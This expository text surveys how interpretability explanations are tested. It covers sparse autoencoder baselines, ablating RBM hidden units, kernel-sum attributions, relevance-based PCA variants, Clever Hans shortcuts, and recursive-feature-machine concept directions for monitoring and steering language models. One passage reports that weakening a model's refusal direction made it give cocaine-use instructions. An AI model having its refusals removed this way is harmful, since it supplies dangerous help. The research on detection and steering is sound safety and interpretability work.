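A readable feature supports only the claim about the data. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. An automated pipeline described each feature in words and scored how well the description fitted. In many settings, trained models and models with random weights got similar scores. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so its readable features can't explain a learned skill. They probably reflect patterns in the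 text that survive random processing.

### Four tests of an explanation

If a feature really explains a model's output, four things should hold:

1. Removing the feature changes the output in the way the explanation predicts.
2. Changing the feature alters what its name refers to and little else.
3. The feature recurs when one retrains the model with another random seed or another sample of data.
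4. The feature does better than a random one, or one from an untrained model.

Removing a feature to see what it does can mislead. If a model outputs the larger of two equal features, removing either one changes nothing, although the output depends entirely on the pair. Even when removal has an effect, it can suggest different explanations of the same distribution. In the four-pixel RBM with Gaussian units, each of the two hidden units links one pair of pixels, but a machine with rotated weights gives every image the same probability as the original does. Removing a unit from the original machine unlinks one pair of pixels and leaves the other pair linked, while removing a unit from the rotated machine leaves all four pixels linked. Retraining can expose this problem, because training may end at either machine.

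Kernel PCA gives the same components whatever the random seed, so only a new sample of data can test whether they recur. Nelson and colleagues point out that a feature that recurs may still not match a true factor.

Random baselines matter even for tests that intervene on a model. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained SAEs with versions restricted to random feature directions or activation patterns. The trained SAEs scored 0.90 for interpretability and 0.72 for causal editing, while the random versions scored 0.87 and 0.73. On artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

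### Removing hidden units from an RBM

In *Hidden Unit Interpretability in RBM Quantum States*, Mummaneni and Sajjan (2026) applied the removal test to RBMs that represent quantum states. Each state describes a ring of N spins, which act like tiny magnets pointing up or down. In the lowest-energy state of these rings, neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions. The RBM assigns every arrangement σ of the spins an amplitude, whose square is proportional to the arrangement's probability:

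ψ(σ) = exp(Σᵢ aᵢσᵢ) Πⱼ 2cosh(bⱼ + Σᵢ Wⱼᵢσᵢ).

Each hidden unit contributes one factor to the product, and removing the unit deletes that factor. Training minimises the energy of the state instead of fitting data.

Mummaneni and Sajjan scored each unit by the correlation between its weights and the alternating pattern −1, 1, −1, 1. In a ring of four spins with eight hidden units, unit 3 scored 0.735. Deleting it caused an energy error of more than 50 per cent and destroyed the alternating correlations between spins, as its weights would suggest. Unit 5 had a similar pattern but smaller weights, and deleting it did less damage. In a ring of eight spins with 16 hidden units, no unit dominated as much.

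The evidence that unit 3 matters comes from deleting it. The pattern score alone would have been weak evidence. If a unit's four weights are random and normally distributed, its correlation with the alternating pattern is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. About 27 per cent of random units would score 0.735 or more, ignoring the sign, and a set of eight would contain at least one such unit 91 per cent of the time.

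They also tried the reverse test, keeping one unit and deleting all the others. No single unit, not even unit 3, could reproduce the alternating correlations.

A larger study covered rings of 8 to 20 spins with two to five hidden units per spin. With ten seeds for each combination, this made 280 machines, of which 279 came within 0.1 per cent of the exact energy. Mummaneni and Sajjan called a unit important if deleting it changed the energy or the correlations by more than 30 per cent. If the important units explained the energy, a machine with only those units should have nearly the same energy as the full one. The errors were:

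| Spins | Energy error with only the important units |
|---|---|
| 8 | 28% |
| 12 | 49% |
| 16 | 2.4% |
| 20 | 114% |

These are the best results for each ring size, because the researchers chose the number of hidden units per spin that gave the smallest error. The one good result kept 40 of the machine's 48 units, so it hardly simplified the machine. For 20 spins, guessing an energy of zero would have been more accurate. Deleting units one at a time evidently doesn't show how they work together. Unlike the remaining units, though, the important units did reproduce the alternating pattern of correlations.

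The number of important units grew roughly as N^0.4, more slowly than the total number of units. But the fits were loose, and the count depends on the 30 per cent threshold. With a threshold of 10 per cent or less, nearly every unit counts as important.

Unit 3 therefore passes the removal test, but the other tests are unresolved. The results from the ten seeds show how much the number of important units varies, but not whether the same kinds of unit reappear. The study also had no untrained baseline. Changing a feature gave a clearer result in the RBM with a unit released for a label, although the researchers did not measure how well flipping that unit preserved the rest of a face.

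### Exact sums over training points

A kernel machine's output is an exact sum with one term for each training point. With training points at −1, 0 and 1 and a Gaussian kernel, a new point at 0.5 has the value 0.456 on the first feature. The training point at 1 contributes 0.722, the one at −1 contributes −0.266, and the one at 0 contributes nothing.

But the contributions depend on how one writes the sum. The figures above use the plain kernel. With the centred kernel, the point at −1 contributes 0.261 and the other point 0.195, and the total is still 0.456. The point at −1 now raises the value instead of lowering it, and contributes more than the other point. Both sums are exact, so we can't tell from exactness alone which training point mattered more.

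An exact sum can also be too long to understand. With 3,000 handwritten digits, it has 3,000 terms, and usually all of them contribute, because the Gaussian kernel is never exactly zero and kernel PCA gives almost every training point a non-zero weight. Some other kernel methods, such as the support vector machine, set many weights to zero. Keeping only the largest terms shortens any sum but makes it an approximation, which needs testing like any other explanation. Even a short sum shows only which training images mattered, not whether the relevant similarity was in the shape of the digit, its slant or the thickness of the pen.

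### Variance is not influence

PCA and kernel PCA rank components by variance, which may not match their influence on a prediction. Suppose a network layer has two activations. The first is symmetric around zero with a standard deviation of 3. The second averages 1 and varies little. If the output equals the second activation, PCA ranks the first highest even though it has no effect on the output.

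*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, reports that PCA did worse than most baselines in recent benchmarks of detecting concepts in language models and steering the models' behaviour.

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, choose directions by their relevance to the output instead. For an image with activation vector a, they compute a second vector c, which measures how strongly the output responds to each activation. The relevance of a direction u is

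R = (u·a)(u·c).

Their principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the directions with the highest average relevance. These are the leading eigenvectors of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ. In the example, c = (0, 1), and PRCA correctly picks the second activation. If c equalled a, the method would be PCA without centring.

PRCA can be wrong. If the first activation averaged 3 instead of 0, the most relevant direction would be (0.58, 0.81), which gives a large weight to an activation that the output ignores.

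To test PRCA on image classifiers, Chormai and colleagues kept a single direction for each class and used it to rank the patches of an image by relevance. They removed the patches in that order and tracked the classifier's output. A faster drop in output gives a lower score, which means a better ranking. The table shows results for three of the classifiers, with relevance computed by the same attribution method.

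| Direction kept | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| PCA | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| PRCA | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| All activations | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |

PRCA was clearly better than PCA on the first two networks. On NFNet-F0, the direction of highest variance did worse than a random one. On ResNet18, the difference between PCA and PRCA was well within the margin of error.

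A second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the activations into several subspaces, each relevant to the output for different images or image regions. For the class "basketball", four subspaces of a VGG16 network highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

Chormai and colleagues compared DRSA with NetDissect, which groups neurons by the human-named concept they match. Whether the named groups beat random subspaces depended on how relevance was computed. With one attribution method, the named groups scored 3.36 on a VGG16 network and random subspaces scored 4.07 (lower is better). With another, the named groups scored 3.30 and random subspaces 2.96, so having a name gave no advantage. DRSA scored best with both methods, at 2.81 and 2.52, but on NFNet-F0 it only tied with a version that ignored how the output responds.

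### Right for the wrong reasons

A feature can influence a model's output and still be the wrong one to rely on. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from people. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) found it in several unsupervised models. Other programs often build on the features of such models, so one flaw can spread to many tasks.

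In one experiment, they trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 from the features of PubMedCLIP, a model of medical images. Its accuracy was 88.6 per cent, averaged over the two classes. But the X-rays came from two collections, one of which contained no COVID-19 cases. The classifier classified every image from that collection correctly. In the other collection, it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the negative images as COVID-19.

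To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues split the similarity between two images' features into contributions from pairs of image regions. PubMedCLIP's features for two COVID-19 images were similar largely because both images had text printed on them. The features still grouped the patients correctly, so a plot of them would have looked convincing.

CLIP, a general model trained on images and their captions, had a similar weakness. A classifier built on its features recognised eight kinds of truck with 85.0 per cent accuracy, but it relied partly on logos. Adding a logo to every image lowered the accuracy to 80.5 per cent. Kauffmann and colleagues then removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy rose to 85.0 per cent on the images with logos and was 85.2 per cent on the originals. Removing the feature had the predicted effect and did little other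 damage, which is better evidence than a readable picture of the feature.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) had already traced such errors mainly to the structure of the models, which kept the models from detecting the relevant features no matter how much data they had.

### Concept directions in language models

Kernel methods can also describe a larger model from outside. The best-known example is the recursive feature machine (RFM), which Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, used to find directions for concepts in the activations of language models. In an example from MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the researchers look for "conspiracy theorist" by collecting activations for 100 prompts about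 conspiracies and 100 other prompts. The RFM then works as follows:

1. Measure the similarity of two activation vectors x and x′ by the kernel exp(−√((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′))/L). L sets the kernel's width, and M is at first the identity matrix.
2. Fit a predictor f to the labels (1 for the concept, 0 otherwise). It is a weighted sum of similarities to all the training examples.
3. Compute the gradient of f at each example, and replace M by the average of ∇f∇fᵀ. This stretches the directions that affect the prediction and shrinks the others.
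4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 a few times. The top eigenvector of M is the concept's direction.

PCA computes its eigenvectors from the data, while the RFM computes them from the gradients of f, a predictor the researchers fitted. The RFM therefore ranks directions by their influence on f, not on the language model's output, which does not establish whether the language model uses those directions.

The detection results are good, but not always because of the kernel. The table shows F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. An F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. The first three methods used the best single layer.

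| Method | Harmful requests | Toxic content | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 0.814 | 0.566 | 0.881 |
| Linear regression | 0.783 | 0.648 | 0.887 |
| LAT, an earlier method based on PCA | 0.667 | 0.160 | 0.850 |
| Asking the language model itself | 0.575 | 0.426 | 0.845 |

The RFM beat the PCA-based method and the model's own answers on all three tasks, but it beat linear regression on only one. Others have since used the RFM as a detector. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), its accuracy on a jailbreak benchmark, averaged over layers, was between 79 and 92 per cent in four language models. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses it to look for motivated reasoning. Successful detection shows only that the activations contain the information.

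Steering comes closer to testing the language model. Researchers add a multiple of the concept's direction to the activations while the model generates text, and see how the text changes. When Beaglehole and colleagues steered two models to translate Python programs into JavaScript, RFM directions worked best, while PCA directions produced no valid translations. For translation between human languages, all the methods worked about equally well.

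UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* describes a study of 512 concepts, including fears, moods and locations. The researchers needed fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor to find and steer a concept. They could not test closed commercial models.

Beaglehole and colleagues themselves raise one objection, that the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best one for steering. Suppose two classes of activations have the same spread, with variance 16 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and their centres differ by (1, 1). The best linear detector uses the direction (0.06, 1), because the first coordinate is much noisier. But turning one class into the other requires a step along (1, 1), about 41 degrees away. Beaglehole and colleagues call it an open question why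 the same direction so often works for both detection and steering.

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared directions for detecting a concept and for changing a model's behaviour across 15 tasks and ten language models. Those computed from activation values were best for detection, while those computed from gradients of the model's own loss were best for changing behaviour. This fits the difference between describing a model's activations and finding what its output responds to.

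Steering results also depend on details that have little to do with the concept. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, varied only which of four tokens at the end of each prompt supplied the RFM's activations. For fears, the success rate ranged from 9 to 75 per cent. Over all 512 concepts, it was 49.3 per cent with the token used in the earlier work and 78.2 per cent when the token was chosen separately for each layer. Further changes raised this to about 95 per cent. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

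Even when pushing the activations along a direction produces a behaviour, this doesn't show that the model normally produces the behaviour that way. Weakening a direction is more informative. When the researchers reduced the concept of refusal, a model gave instructions for using cocaine, which suggests that its refusals had depended on something along that direction. But subtracting a fixed amount can push activations past their normal range, so this isn't the same as removing the concept. Erasing parts of speech from LLaMA was a cleaner test, because it removed the information itself and had a random control.

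Few published studies seem to apply kernel PCA itself to network activations. Curveball steering is one example, and *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) also uses kernels for steering. Most of the RBM research described so far is about the RBMs' own units.

### Do simple models explain themselves?

This testing may be necessary only for complicated models, if a simple model with readable parts is its own explanation. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, write that the features learned by simple methods such as PCA are relatively easy for scientists to interpret. They also report an objection from an earlier article that even linear models are not inherently interpretable.

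A small example supports the objection. Suppose a model computes 5a − 4b, where a and b are almost always equal. Someone reading the weights would conclude that b strongly lowers the output. But in the data, the output rises by about 1 whenever a and b rise together by 1. The whole formula is visible, but the reader also needs to know that a and b move together to understand how the output behaves.

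Kauffmann and colleagues (in the 2024 study) provide a more realistic test with D2Neighbors, a model that detects defects in photographs of manufactured products. It compares a photograph x with N photographs u₁, …, u_N of products without defects. Up to a constant factor, the anomaly score is

−log[(1/N) Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²)],

where γ is a positive constant. This is the negative logarithm of an average of Gaussian kernels, so D2Neighbors is about as simple as a kernel machine can be. The researchers chose γ so that each score effectively depended on about a quarter of the training images.

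D2Neighbors did well on five product categories, with an F1 score of 0.92. Kauffmann and colleagues then switched to a program that smooths the photographs properly when shrinking them. The F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of defects the model missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent, even though the images were of better quality.

D2Neighbors uses the squared distance between two images, which equals the sum of their squared differences at every spatial frequency, from broad shapes to the finest grain. It therefore counted fine grain as evidence of a defect, and smoothing removed much of that grain. The researchers could have seen this in the formula, but they found it by splitting the scores into frequencies. Blurring the images before they reached the model raised the F1 score to 0.94 with the old program and 0.93 with the new one.

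A stronger version of the reply is to build the model out of named parts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that converts its internal state into a sum of concept contributions just before the output. Some concepts have labels and others do not. The score of each possible next word is a linear function of the concept activations, so one can calculate each concept's contribution exactly. Fitting features to a finished model leaves doubt about whether the output depends on them, and this design removes that doubt.

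Labelled concepts may still account for less than half of a word's score, for example if one adds 2 and unlabelled concepts add 3. An ordinary transformer also still computes each concept's activation from the text, so its label may be wrong. A concept labelled "medicine" might respond to the layout of a hospital letter, much as PubMedCLIP's features responded to printed text. Testing this would require changing the layout and the medical content separately and checking which one changes the concept's activation.
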